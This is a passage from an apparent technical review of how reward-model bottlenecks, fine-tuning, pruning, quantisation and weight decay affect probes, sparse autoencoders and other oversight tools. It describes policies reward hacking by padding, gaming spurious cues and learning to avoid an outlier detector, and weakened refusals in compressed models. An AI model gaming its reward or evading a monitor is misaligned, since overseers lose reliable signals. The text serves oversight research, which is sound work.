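These results are compatible, because a probe can still work after the feature's direction has rotated a good deal. If the direction rotates by 30 degrees and nothing else changes, the old probe still registers 87% of the feature's strength; after 60 degrees, it registers half. Even then, the probe may rank most harmful requests above harmless ones, which keeps its AUROC high. But after the 60-degree rotation, an alarm with a threshold at 60% of the old full strength misses every request that used to score exactly full strength. An overseer who reuses a probe should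 therefore check its alarm rate on labelled examples from the fine-tuned model, and refit both the direction and the threshold if that rate has changed.

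## What does an information bottleneck remove from a reward model?

A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to give each answer a single score. Some developers add an explicit information bottleneck, which combines a narrow objective with a strong penalty. These are the conditions under which training is most likely to discard features that overseers need.

### Why reward models learn the wrong cues

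To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The model gives each answer a score r, and training minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)).

This loss is 0.69 when the two answers score the same and 0.05 when the chosen answer scores 3 points higher. Developers then use the scores as the reward when they train another language model, the policy, with reinforcement learning.

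The labels show which answer people preferred, but not why. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* points out that people usually prefer detailed answers, which contain more words. A reward model can therefore predict many labels from length alone, and the policy learns to pad its answers. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write that in such training, the reward and people's real preference for the answers usually rise together at first, but later the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse.

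### How InfoRM works

InfoRM puts a variational information bottleneck between the language model and the score.

1. The encoder, a language model with an extra output layer, reads the prompt and answer. It outputs a mean μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ for each dimension k of a short representation.
2. Random noise εₖ with a standard deviation of 1 turns these into the representation itself, tₖ = μₖ + σₖεₖ.
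3. A small network, the decoder, computes the score from this representation.
4. Training minimises the preference loss plus λ times a penalty for each of the two answers. The penalty is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and a standard normal one, ½ Σₖ (μₖ² + σₖ² − 1 − ln σₖ²).

Here λ is 1/β in the earlier notation for the information bottleneck, so a larger λ means more compression. Miao and colleagues got the best results with 128 dimensions and λ = 0.1.

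A dimension with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every answer adds no penalty and contains only noise. Suppose another dimension separates two kinds of answer, with means of +0.95 and −0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Its penalty is 1.2 per answer, which adds 0.24 to the loss for each pair. Storing the feature this clearly reduces the total loss only if it lowers the average preference loss by more than 0.24. The encoder can also store the feature less clearly, for a smaller penalty.

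Rare features are at a disadvantage even when they are decisive. Suppose a fraction p of answers contain a dangerous instruction, people always reject those answers, and the other cues leave the choice at 50–50. Marking such an answer costs at least about λ ln(1/p), and the most it can save is ln 2. An ideal bottleneck therefore keeps the feature only if

p > 2^(−1/λ).

At λ = 0.1 the threshold is about one answer in 1,000, and at λ = 0.2 it is one in 32. A feature that occurs in one answer in 10,000 would be lost in both cases. (If the other cues favour the dangerous answer, marking it saves more, and the threshold is lower.)

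### What InfoRM achieved

Miao and colleagues first ran a simulation in which a 7-billion-parameter model stood in for the human judges. The quality of the policy's answers kept rising with InfoRM but eventually fell with a standard reward model, especially when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

They then trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on real human preferences and had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's answer in 54.5% of cases and the answer from a policy trained with a standard reward model in 12.0%, with ties in the rest. When the standard policy was also trained with a KL penalty, the figures were 49.0% and 19.5%. The InfoRM policy also wrote shorter answers and, in the examples they examined, refused fewer harmless requests.

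The bottleneck also helped detect reward hacking. GPT-4 labelled answers as hacked if they were excessively cautious, off-topic or repetitive. In InfoRM's compressed space, these answers mostly lay far from the answers the policy had given before reinforcement learning. In a standard reward model's space, outliers were often normal answers. Collapsed image classifiers similarly make unfamiliar images easier to detect.

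Miao and colleagues turned this into a warning signal by grouping the policy's answers into clusters and measuring the distance dᵢ from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer from before reinforcement learning. Their index is Σ nᵢdᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of answers in cluster i. In one run with a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, as the outliers appeared, so a developer could have stopped training at that point.

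A follow-up, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found the same pattern with four language models and fifteen datasets. It replaced the index with a distance that allows for how much each direction normally varies:

d² = (**t** − **m**)ᵀ **C**⁻¹ (**t** − **m**),

where **m** and **C** are the mean and covariance of the representations of answers from before reinforcement learning. The test flags an answer if fewer than 1% of those earlier answers should lie as far out. With 128 dimensions, d² averages 128 for ordinary answers, and the threshold is about 168. An answer that lies five standard deviations out in one direction and is typical in all the others scores about 152, so the test misses it. The method is better at catching answers that are odd in many ways at once than answers with a single worrying feature.

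The follow-up also subtracted a multiple of d from the reward, which reduced the hacking that InfoRM had left on harmlessness prompts. A policy trained this way learns to avoid the detector, so a low number of outliers is no longer good evidence that hacking is rare. Results also improved in GPT-4's comparisons, which provide separate evidence.

### Cues that predict the labels

A bottleneck removes information that does not help predict people's choices. But length does help predict them, so it isn't obvious why InfoRM's answers got shorter. Suppose half of all answers are long, detail alone decides which answer people prefer, and length matches detail nine times in ten. Once the representation contains detail, adding length takes another 0.47 bits per answer without improving predictions. An ideal bottleneck would therefore drop length, but only if the reward model had learned to recognise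 detail.

Training puts little pressure on an information bottleneck to remove a bad cue that almost always accompanies good answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately created this situation. They trained a policy to mention "AI" often in its better answers but not in its worse ones, then collected preferences based on quality alone. When only one answer in a pair mentioned "AI", that answer was labelled the better one 99.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a standard reward model raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100%. With InfoRM, a reward model that uses an information bottleneck, the share peaked at 59%, but answer quality improved little.

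Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, also found that InfoRM gives partial protection. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In tests where the phrase was equally common in both, the standard reward model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than a version trained on clean data, and InfoRM was 4.0 points less accurate.

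In the same paper, however, InfoRM did badly on mathematics. A policy trained with it solved 49.9% of problems from test sets outside the training data, compared with 83.1% for a policy trained with the standard reward model and 80.0% before reinforcement learning. The two reward models were almost equally accurate at choosing the better of two answers (82.5% and 83.0%). The InfoRM policy's answers stopped ending in the required format. If both answers in nearly every training pair used that format, it contained almost no information about which answer was labelled better, and a bottleneck would tend to discard it. That would explain the result, because the policy could then drop the format without losing any reward, although a poorly chosen penalty weight could also have contributed.

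### Features on either side of the bottleneck

In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla (2026) trained reward models on safety-oriented preference data at several penalty strengths, then trained SAEs on the representations just before and just after the bottleneck to see what it removed. The bottleneck removed the spurious features entirely, but it also weakened the features relevant to safety. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, even the model with the best penalty strength had a lower average score than the model without a bottleneck.

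Liu and Shukla conclude that the bottleneck produces specialised "safety auditors" at the expense of general judgement. This can be true even though the safety features got weaker. If a bottleneck halves the safety features and removes most others, the score depends relatively more on safety but reflects it less precisely.

The strength of this evidence is hard to judge from the published abstract, which leaves out the number of features, the penalty strengths, the reward models used, who labelled the features as spurious or safety-relevant, and whether the result held across random seeds. The number of features matters because a 100% drop means much less for three features than for three hundred. SAE dictionaries also vary from seed to seed and can miss faint features, so new probes on both sides of the bottleneck would help to show whether the bottleneck removed the spurious features or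 the SAE missed them.

The RewardBench result also conflicts with the 2025 follow-up to InfoRM, where the bottlenecked model beat the standard one for all four language models, by 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points. Training data may explain the difference, since the follow-up used preferences about both helpfulness and harmlessness. Training mostly on safety-related comparisons does less to make a bottleneck keep the information a reward model needs to judge ordinary answers.

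### Compression without a bottleneck

Ordinary fine-tuning can also compress a reward model. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned two strong open reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single domain. In some runs, the labels favoured harmful medical or financial advice. In a control run, both answers in each pair gave sound medical advice, and the labels favoured the politer one.

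In every case, the spread of the model's scores on RewardBench 2 shrank by a factor of 3 to 6. The model computes its score from the last token's activation. In the Llama-based model, the angle between that token's activations for sound and harmful advice fell from about 28 degrees to 4 or less, even in the politeness run. Weight decay can't have caused this, because with the settings used it would need on the order of 10 million steps to have much effect, and training took 63 steps.

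Much of the information was still available in the activations of other tokens. When Puri and Prakash averaged the activations over all of an answer's tokens, the angle fell by at most 8.5 degrees. An auditor who probes only the last token could therefore greatly overestimate how much information the model has lost.

The politeness run made the reward model worse at separating sound advice from harmful advice, as well as changing the scale of its scores. Before fine-tuning, sound advice scored 37.1 points higher than harmful advice on average, with a standard deviation of 13.3. Afterwards the lead was 3.0 points with a standard deviation of 2.3, so it fell from 2.8 standard deviations to 1.3. The model scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of pairs, up from none before fine-tuning.

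Accuracy benchmarks largely miss this kind of compression because they measure only which answer scores highest. The two runs on harmful advice lowered the Llama-based model's overall accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.8 and 5.3 percentage points, yet the resulting models preferred harmful advice in 86% and 97% of pairs from domains outside their training data. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the politeness run, so the finding that accuracy fell by less than 5.5 points applies only to the harmful-advice runs.

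Smaller margins can also affect the policy. If the spread of rewards shrinks fivefold and the developer doesn't rescale the rewards or change the KL penalty, the penalty constrains the policy as strongly as one five times larger did before.

### Who decides what is spurious?

In InfoRM, the preference labels and the penalty weight determine what information the bottleneck keeps. Developers don't have to list the unwanted cues in advance, which is useful because they can't foresee them all. But the objective doesn't treat safety-relevant information differently from any other. A tendency to refuse, for example, is an unwanted cue when the request is harmless but a necessary one when the request is dangerous. If the training data contain few dangerous requests, the bottleneck may keep too little information to distinguish the two cases.

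Which features an auditor wants kept depends on what they are checking. If they are checking whether the reward depends on length, they should welcome the removal of length information, because a score cannot depend on information missing from the representation it is computed from. But an auditor looking for false claims in a policy's answers may want to read features that the reward never used. The layers before the bottleneck may still contain those features, as may a standard reward model trained on the same data. *SAFER* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses SAEs to study safety-relevant features in reward models.

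Reading other layers does not restore information the score has lost, though. The policy learns only from the reward, which may penalise unsafe answers less if the bottleneck weakens a safety feature.

Other designs keep the information that a bottleneck would discard. Yang and colleagues compute the reward from one bottlenecked representation, but store the remaining information in a second one and train the two together to reconstruct the original activations. Their policy solved 89.6% of the mathematics problems on which the InfoRM policy had scored 49.9%, so a reward model with a bottleneck can still work well. An auditor could also search the second representation for information that the reward doesn't use. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) leaves the trained reward model unchanged and uses an SAE to correct unstable features only when the model scores an answer.

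*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* instead computes the reward from concepts that people have named and labelled. An auditor can see which concepts the developers chose, but the bottleneck has no concept for a problem that nobody thought to name.

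## Do interpretable features survive pruning and quantisation?

Developers often compress a finished model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Unlike weight decay, or training with mostly zero weights from the start, compression is usually not followed by training that could repair any damage. An auditor may have built probes and SAEs on the original model, while users talk to the compressed one.

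### Removing and rounding weights

Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. It ignores the inputs, although a small weight on a large input can affect the output more than a large weight on a small input. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte and colleagues therefore measure the damage as perturbation energy, the average squared change in a layer's output.

Let **x** be the layer's input, W its weight matrix and ΔW the change that pruning makes. The output changes by ΔW**x**, and the squared length of that change is **x**ᵀΔWᵀΔW**x**. Written out, this is a sum of products xᵢxⱼ, each multiplied by a number that depends only on ΔW. Averaging over inputs replaces each product with its average, which is an entry of the matrix Σ = E[**xx**ᵀ]. The perturbation energy is therefore

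ε² = E|ΔW**x**|² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

Suppose an output has weights of 0.1 and 0.2 on two uncorrelated inputs with mean squares of 100 and 1. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.1, and the resulting change in the output has an energy (mean square) of 0.1² × 100 = 1. Removing the 0.2 instead would give an energy of only 0.2² × 1 = 0.04. Wanda, a pruning method that uses both weights and activations, removes the 0.2. It multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input, measured on a small sample of text, and removes the weights with the lowest scores in each row. This minimises the energy under the assumption that the inputs are uncorrelated.

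SparseGPT also accounts for correlations between inputs and adjusts the remaining weights. If two inputs with a mean square of 1 are always equal and have weights of 0.3 and 0.2, removing the second weight creates a mean squared error of 0.04 in the output. Raising the first weight to 0.5 brings the error back to zero.

Quantisation keeps all the weights but stores them less precisely. The simplest version, round-to-nearest, replaces each weight w with the closest multiple of a step s:

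w′ = s · round(w/s), with s = (largest |w| in the row) / (2^(b−1) − 1),

where b is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a row is 0.62, the step at 6 bits is 0.02, so 0.013 becomes 0.02 and 0.009 becomes 0. At 4 bits the step is about 0.089, and every weight smaller than about 0.044 becomes zero. Coarse rounding therefore includes some magnitude pruning. Each bit removed roughly doubles the step and quadruples the average squared error in the weights.

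Pruning and quantisation don't necessarily remove a feature completely. Pruning does remove it if every weight that carries the feature is set to zero and no residual connection bypasses the layer. But if a compressed linear layer still maps different inputs to different outputs, it has only re-encoded the feature, and a new linear probe can recover it. In a real model, errors also pass through nonlinear steps and build up over many layers, so we need experiments to find out whether features survive.

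### Two tests of survival

One test applies the original model's SAE to the compressed model, which shows whether an existing monitor still works. The other trains a new SAE on the compressed model and compares the two dictionaries for matching directions. A new SAE can follow features that have moved, but its features may also differ from the original's because of the random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports that only 30% of features recurred across seeds in one large SAE for Llama 3 8B.

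In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B with Wanda, then trained new SAEs on the pruned models. The original SAEs worked about as well as the new ones on reconstruction and related measures. For one set of activations in Gemma, the original SAE preserved the pruned model's output slightly better, scoring 0.852 against 0.824. Retraining an SAE after Wanda pruning may therefore bring little benefit, although similar scores don't show that each latent kept its meaning.

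### Fewer bits, blurrier latents

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) applied the first test to each latent separately. Duan ran the same text through the original and quantised models, passed both sets of activations through the original SAE, and correlated each latent's two series of values. A latent counted as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5.

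The results for Gemma-2-2B cover 7,144 latents at layer 12. A negative change in perplexity is an improvement.

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text better than before quantisation, yet nearly a fifth of the latents had degraded. At 6 bits, almost half had degraded, but none fell below 0.5, so their signals were not destroyed. A developer who accepts a quantised model because its perplexity has barely changed could therefore miss a substantial change in the latents that an SAE-based monitor reads.

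The 51.3% figure depends heavily on the cut-off. The median correlation at 6 bits was 0.903, just above the cut-off of 0.9. In the smaller Pythia-70M, 62% of latents survived at 6 bits with a cut-off of 0.9, and 80% with a cut-off of 0.8.

A simple model for interpreting these correlations assumes that rounding adds independent noise to a latent. The correlation is then 1/√(1 + n), where n is the noise variance divided by the latent's variance. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an n of 0.23. If n is 0.1 at 7 bits and quadruples with each bit removed, the correlation falls from 0.95 to 0.85 at 6 bits and 0.62 at 5 bits. The correlation for Duan's median latent fell more slowly, from 0.95 to 0.90 and 0.78. The model predicts that correlations fall gradually, with no precision at which all latents fail together.

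Correlation also doesn't measure changes in scale. If a latent's activation halves on every token, its correlation with the old values is still 1 and it counts as surviving, but an alarm set on that latent may never go off if it keeps its old threshold.

The improvement in perplexity at 7 bits is weaker evidence than it looks, because the original Gemma model performed unusually badly. Its perplexity was 459, while Pythia-70M, which is about thirty times smaller, scored 68 in a similar test. Duan's second test gave Gemma more context, which brought its perplexity down to 46, and rounding to 7 or 6 bits still improved it. But if something in the set-up was already impairing the model, a small disturbance might have helped by accident. Pythia supports the main point more clearly, because its perplexity rose by only 2.3% at 7 bits while 14% of its latents degraded.

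Survival also depended on the layer. At 6 bits, 99.95% of Pythia's latents survived at layer 2, compared with 62% at layer 4. We would expect this if rounding errors build up from layer to layer, and it gives overseers a reason to try probes at earlier layers of a quantised model.

Duan left out every latent active on 0.1% of tokens or fewer, which excluded more than half of Gemma's dictionary and over 80% of Pythia's. A latent for a rare kind of misbehaviour would probably be excluded.

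### Different methods damage the same latents

Duan also pruned Gemma by magnitude until its perplexity was close to the 6-bit version's, which took only 16% sparsity. Pruning degraded or damaged 61.4% of the latents, and rounding 48.7%. The number of latents affected by both, divided by the number affected by either, was 0.79. Unrelated sets of these sizes would give about 0.37, and the highest possible value is 48.7/61.4, which is also 0.79. So pruning harmed nearly every latent that rounding harmed.

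A latent's peak activation in the original model was the best single predictor of its survival. After rounding to 6 bits, 5% of Gemma's latents in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. This fits the noise model, since the same disturbance has less effect on a strong signal. Before compressing a model, a developer could use peak activations to predict which SAE-based alarms are most at risk.

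### When reconstruction looks sound

Gupte and colleagues tested how accurately the original SAE rebuilds the activations after pruning and what an auditor can do with it. They removed half of Gemma-2-2B's weights with each of the three methods. The table gives averages for the middle layers, 9 to 17.

| Pruning method | Perturbation energy | Output preserved | Variance explained | Bias removal | Selectivity |
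|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.989 | 0.876 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Magnitude | 47.1 | 0.964 | 0.778 | 0.130 | 0.009 |
| Wanda | 21.2 | 0.989 | 0.851 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| SparseGPT | 20.7 | 0.987 | 0.828 | 0.210 | 0.026 |

The last two columns measure the effects of removing latents. For the bias test, researchers train a classifier on biographies in which, for example, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so that it learns to use gender as a shortcut. They then set a few gender-related latents to zero and measure how much less the classifier relies on gender. For the selectivity test, they remove the latents for one class and check whether only that class's probe gets worse.

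After magnitude pruning, the output score was still high at 0.964, but bias removal had fallen by 57% and selectivity by 79%. An auditor who checked only the output score might have kept relying on latents that no longer gave useful control.

That score can make a large increase in harm look small, because zero on its scale means deleting the layer's activations altogether. The unpruned model's 0.989 means that inserting the SAE's reconstruction did 1.1% as much harm as deleting the activations. A score of 0.964 means 3.6%, so the relative harm had roughly tripled. The variance explained also fell noticeably, so at least one reconstruction measure did reflect the problem.

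The magnitude-pruned model may also have been too badly damaged for anyone to use. A separate study, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026), removed half the weights of the same model by magnitude, and its perplexity rose from 410 to about 303,000. That is worse than giving equal probability to every token in Gemma's vocabulary of roughly 256,000. The study used one size threshold for the whole network, so the two pruned models may differ. Still, the results for Wanda and SparseGPT, where intervention scores fell by 21% to 39%, are more relevant to models that someone might deploy.

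Perturbation energy explains why magnitude pruning does the most damage. Gupte and colleagues prove that if changing an activation by some distance changes the SAE's output by at most L times that distance, then

error after pruning ≤ error before pruning + (1 + L) · |ΔW**x**|.

The 1 comes from the shift in the activation, and the L from the SAE's response to that shift. However, the SAEs for Gemma use JumpReLU, whose latents jump from zero to their threshold, so no finite L holds for them. The energy also does not predict the smaller differences. SparseGPT had slightly less energy than Wanda in the middle layers but did worse in every other column of the table.

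A layer's own energy also does not show how much its SAE will degrade. The middle layers had the lowest energy but the worst damage, averaged over all the measures. Gupte and colleagues attribute this to errors inherited from earlier layers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the late layers inherit even more. Individual layers also varied a good deal. In layers 22 and 23, for example, bias removal worked better after magnitude pruning than before it.

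In a preliminary test, Wanda pruning left the model with a perplexity of 148 when early layers lost a smaller share of their weights than later ones, compared with 212 when every layer lost the same share. Average sparsity was the same in both cases. Protecting the early layers might also help an auditor's tools, but lower perplexity alone doesn't establish that.

### Do rare features survive best?

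Borobia and colleagues used the second test. They pruned Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, then trained new SAEs on the pruned models. They counted a latent in the original model's SAE as surviving if it and a latent in the pruned model's SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Rare latents survived far more often than common ones. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents had a match, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. With Wanda at 50% sparsity, the figures were 65% and 0.6%. Rare latents survived more often in all three models. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features share many weights and so are easier to damage, while rare ones depend on more specialised weights. If so, this would help overseers, because the behaviour they look for is often rare.

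But the match rates Borobia and colleagues report are suspiciously high. When they trained two SAEs with different seeds on the same model, only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents matched, compared with 50% to 80% between an original and a lightly pruned model. They take this gap as evidence that the comparison measures real effects of pruning and not random variation between SAEs. But a pruned model cannot be more similar to the original than the original is to itself, so something other than the model must have made the SAEs similar. The most likely explanation is that the SAEs shared a starting point, because seed 0 was the reference for comparisons between original and pruned models.

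A shared start would make rare latents especially likely to match. A TopK SAE updates a latent mainly on inputs where that latent is among the most active, so a rare latent gets few updates and may end close to where it began. If two latents start in the same direction and training moves each in an unrelated direction until its cosine with the start is c, their cosine with each other is c². They therefore count as a match whenever c is at least 0.84, even if they have learned nothing in common.

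SAE latents can easily stay that close to their starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues found that most latents in one SAE had barely changed direction after 5% of training, although the SAE already explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end. After 10%, cosines with the starting directions were still concentrated around 0.8. Borobia and colleagues trained for less time and with a lower learning rate. Summed over all steps, their learning rate comes to about 0.5 for the full 20,000-step runs, assuming it fell to nearly zero by the end, compared with about 1.2 for the first 5% of Korznikov's run. The comparison is rough because the SAEs differ in design, but it suggests that many of Borobia's latents had little chance to move far.

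Results from the most heavily damaged models support the same conclusion. At 50% magnitude sparsity, Llama's perplexity rose from 17.7 to 2,583, yet 77% of its rarest latents had a match. Two SAEs trained on the intact Llama with different seeds shared only 2.3% of their latents overall. A model that had almost lost the ability to predict text is unlikely to have kept its rare features so well.

A shared start can't explain all of the results. Overall survival in Gemma 3 fell from 73% at 20% magnitude sparsity to 1% at 60%, so the pruned activations clearly did move latents. The losses among common latents, which get the most training, may well reflect real changes in the model. The shared start mainly casts doubt on the high survival of rare latents.

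Researchers could settle the question by repeating the matching with the original and pruned models' SAEs trained from different seeds, then comparing the match rate with the 2–4% found for two seeds on one model. The claim would be much stronger if rare latents still matched more often than common ones, and by a wider margin than they do across seeds on the original model. Focusing on latents that recur across seeds would also help, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that these carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction.

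Duan avoided the seed problem by using one SAE for both models, and he also found that rarer latents survived better after he controlled for other statistics. One of those statistics was average activation over all tokens, which equals how often a latent is active times how strong it is when active. For example, a latent active on 1% of tokens at strength 1 has the same average, 0.01, as one active on 0.1% of tokens at strength 10. When the average is held fixed, the rarer latent is therefore always the stronger one, so his result for rarity may largely be a result for strength. Without controls, common latents were still somewhat more vulnerable, but peak activation made much more difference. Because of his 0.1% cut-off, his data also cannot confirm Borobia's claim for the rarest latents.

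Borobia and colleagues also deleted latents one at a time, and found that deleting the best-matched and worst-matched ones had almost the same effect on the model's output. They conclude that surviving latents are no more important to the model than lost ones, but their measurement probably could not have detected a difference. Deleting a single latent from the original Gemma 3 appeared to change the output by 0.70 nats on average, which is a very large effect for one latent out of 9,216. Most of that change probably came from replacing the activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which was done in every test regardless of which latent was deleted.

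### Refusals in pruned vision-language models

In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked at safety behaviour as well as features. They gave 420 harmful requests to LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about images, and used another language model to sort the answers. The figures are percentages of all answers.

| Type of answer | Original | Wanda, 30% | Wanda, 50% | 4-bit weights |
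|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent refusal | 39.0 | 31.7 | 22.0 | 33.9 |
| Incoherent answer | 0.0 | 3.8 | 22.0 | 1.9 |
| Compliance | 61.0 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 64.2 |

Removing half the weights cut genuine refusals by almost half. The model also complied slightly less often, because more than a fifth of its answers made no sense. A test that counted every answer without harmful content as a refusal would have shown a small improvement in safety. Among coherent answers, the share of refusals fell from 39% to 28%, so incoherence doesn't account for the whole decline. The drop in refusals under 4-bit quantisation was small, and with 420 requests, chance could explain much of it.

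Elluru and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model responsible for refusal. They ranked components by how strongly each affected the choice between refusing and complying, then removed half the weights in the top 30. The refusal rate was 32.5%, almost the same as when they pruned 30 random components (32.6%). Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on many components, and a developer could not have protected it by leaving those 30 unpruned.

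Elluru and colleagues compared features before and after compression in two other models, BLIP-VQA and LLaVA-v1.5-7B. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one set of latents for two models but gives each latent a separate direction in each model. After Wanda pruning, the original and pruned versions of each model shared over 90% of latents, but the average cosine between a latent's two directions was only 0.10 in BLIP-VQA and 0.47 in LLaVA. With 4-bit weights, the original and quantised versions shared 64% of latents in BLIP-VQA and 76% in LLaVA, with cosines of about 0.7. Elluru and colleagues conclude that pruning keeps features but rotates them, while quantisation replaces some and leaves the rest nearly aligned.

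If pruning rotated most features that far, an SAE trained on the original model should fail badly on the pruned one. The language-model SAEs described above still worked reasonably well after Wanda pruning, though vision encoders may respond differently. The crosscoders also had only about 470 training examples for thousands of latents, and in the reported settings 61% to 86% of the latents were dead after Wanda pruning. A dead latent's two directions may have stayed close to their random starting values. If the averages include such latents, they could look like shared features that pruning had rotated. The starting weights could therefore exaggerate the change here, whereas they may have hidden it in Borobia's comparison.

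The refusal results describe behaviour, so they don't show whether the pruned model still represents a request as harmful. A model can do so and still comply or answer incoherently. An overseer who wants to detect harmful requests in a compressed model should therefore fit and test a probe on that model's own activations, whether or not its refusal rate has changed.

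## Can regularisation make a model easier to interpret?

Regularisation can also remove the parts of a network that make it hard to interpret. The best-studied example is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and much later learns a rule that works on new examples.

### Grokking

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100%.

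By then, the network was adding by rotation. It represents a number as an angle, 2πk/113 times the number, for several values of k called frequencies. It combines the angles for a and b with standard trigonometric identities and gives each candidate answer c a score that is roughly a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over the frequencies. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. One frequency would not be enough, because with k = 14 alone an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they count equally, the same wrong answer scores 1.4 and the right one scores 5. Deleting any of the five from the output made the loss much worse, while deleting everything else cut the loss by 70%.

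To see when this circuit took over, Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies from the outputs at each stage of training and measured the loss on the training examples. This loss fell for the first 1,400 passes, so the network was memorising. From then until pass 9,400, this loss rose while the ordinary training loss stayed flat, so the network was coming to depend on rotation. Accuracy on new sums jumped only after that, when weight decay removed the memorised answers and the sum of squared weights dropped sharply. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regulariser.

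Weight decay has this effect because memorising takes more weight for every additional example, whereas the rotation circuit takes a fixed amount. Suppose memorising adds 2 to the sum of squared weights per example and the circuit adds 3,000 in total. The circuit then has the smaller sum for any training set of more than 1,500 examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that Varma and colleagues explained grokking in 2023 as a competition of this kind and correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising when trained further on too few examples. Weight decay therefore keeps the solution with the smaller sum of squared weights, whether or not people can read it.

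He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, study single neurons in a two-layer network that adds modulo 23. Each neuron starts with a mixture of frequencies. The frequency that starts strongest and best aligned between the two layers grows fastest, and weight decay prunes the others. In their mathematical analysis, which has no weight penalty, one frequency still comes to dominate each neuron. Weight decay may therefore help mainly by removing memorised answers that obscure the readable structure, and less by creating that structure.

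The network in this case did become simpler, and the simplicity does not depend on a particular tool. But weight decay also removed the memorised examples, which an auditor would look for to find out whether a developer had trained a network on certain private records.

### Weight decay and SAEs in vision transformers

*Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* (ICML 2026) tested weight decay on a more ordinary task than modular addition, which, unlike most tasks, has one exact rule. The researchers trained 64 small vision transformers on pictures of traffic signs with various settings, then fitted SAEs to them. Weight decay affected the SAEs more than any other setting did. In a further series of models that differed only in weight decay, the SAEs reused the same few latents below a sharp threshold near 0.01, and diverse latents appeared above it.

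This result is the opposite of what we would expect if regularisation removed the features that interpretability depends on. Across the 64 models, SAEs with fewer dead latents and more clearly defined latents also preserved more of the model's performance in the deep layers. This correlation doesn't show that better latents caused better performance, because weight decay could have improved both separately. The matched series is stronger evidence because it changes one setting at a time, and it supports the claim that weight decay changes what an SAE finds.

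The models above the weight decay threshold may not have had more features. Without much weight decay, a few directions in the activations might grow so large that they dominate the SAE's reconstruction error. The SAE would then use its latents on those directions and miss the rest. Weight decay could shrink the large directions, letting the SAE find features that were already there. Linear probes for the colour, shape and symbol of each sign would help to decide between these explanations. If the probes worked equally well on both sides of the threshold, weight decay would have made the features easier for the SAE to find without adding any.

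Traffic signs are also a convenient test case, because most of what a person would want to name in the picture helps to identify the sign. An overseer might need a feature that the label doesn't depend on, such as whether it was raining. Weight decay tends to shrink differences within a class, so it could easily remove information about the weather even if an SAE trained on the model learns more diverse latents for signs.

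A developer also shouldn't simply raise weight decay. In preliminary runs with small vision transformers, part of their work on neural collapse, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy on both training and validation images fell quickly when the penalty was too strong. The 0.01 threshold isn't universal, because the effect of weight decay also depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

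### Training with mostly zero weights

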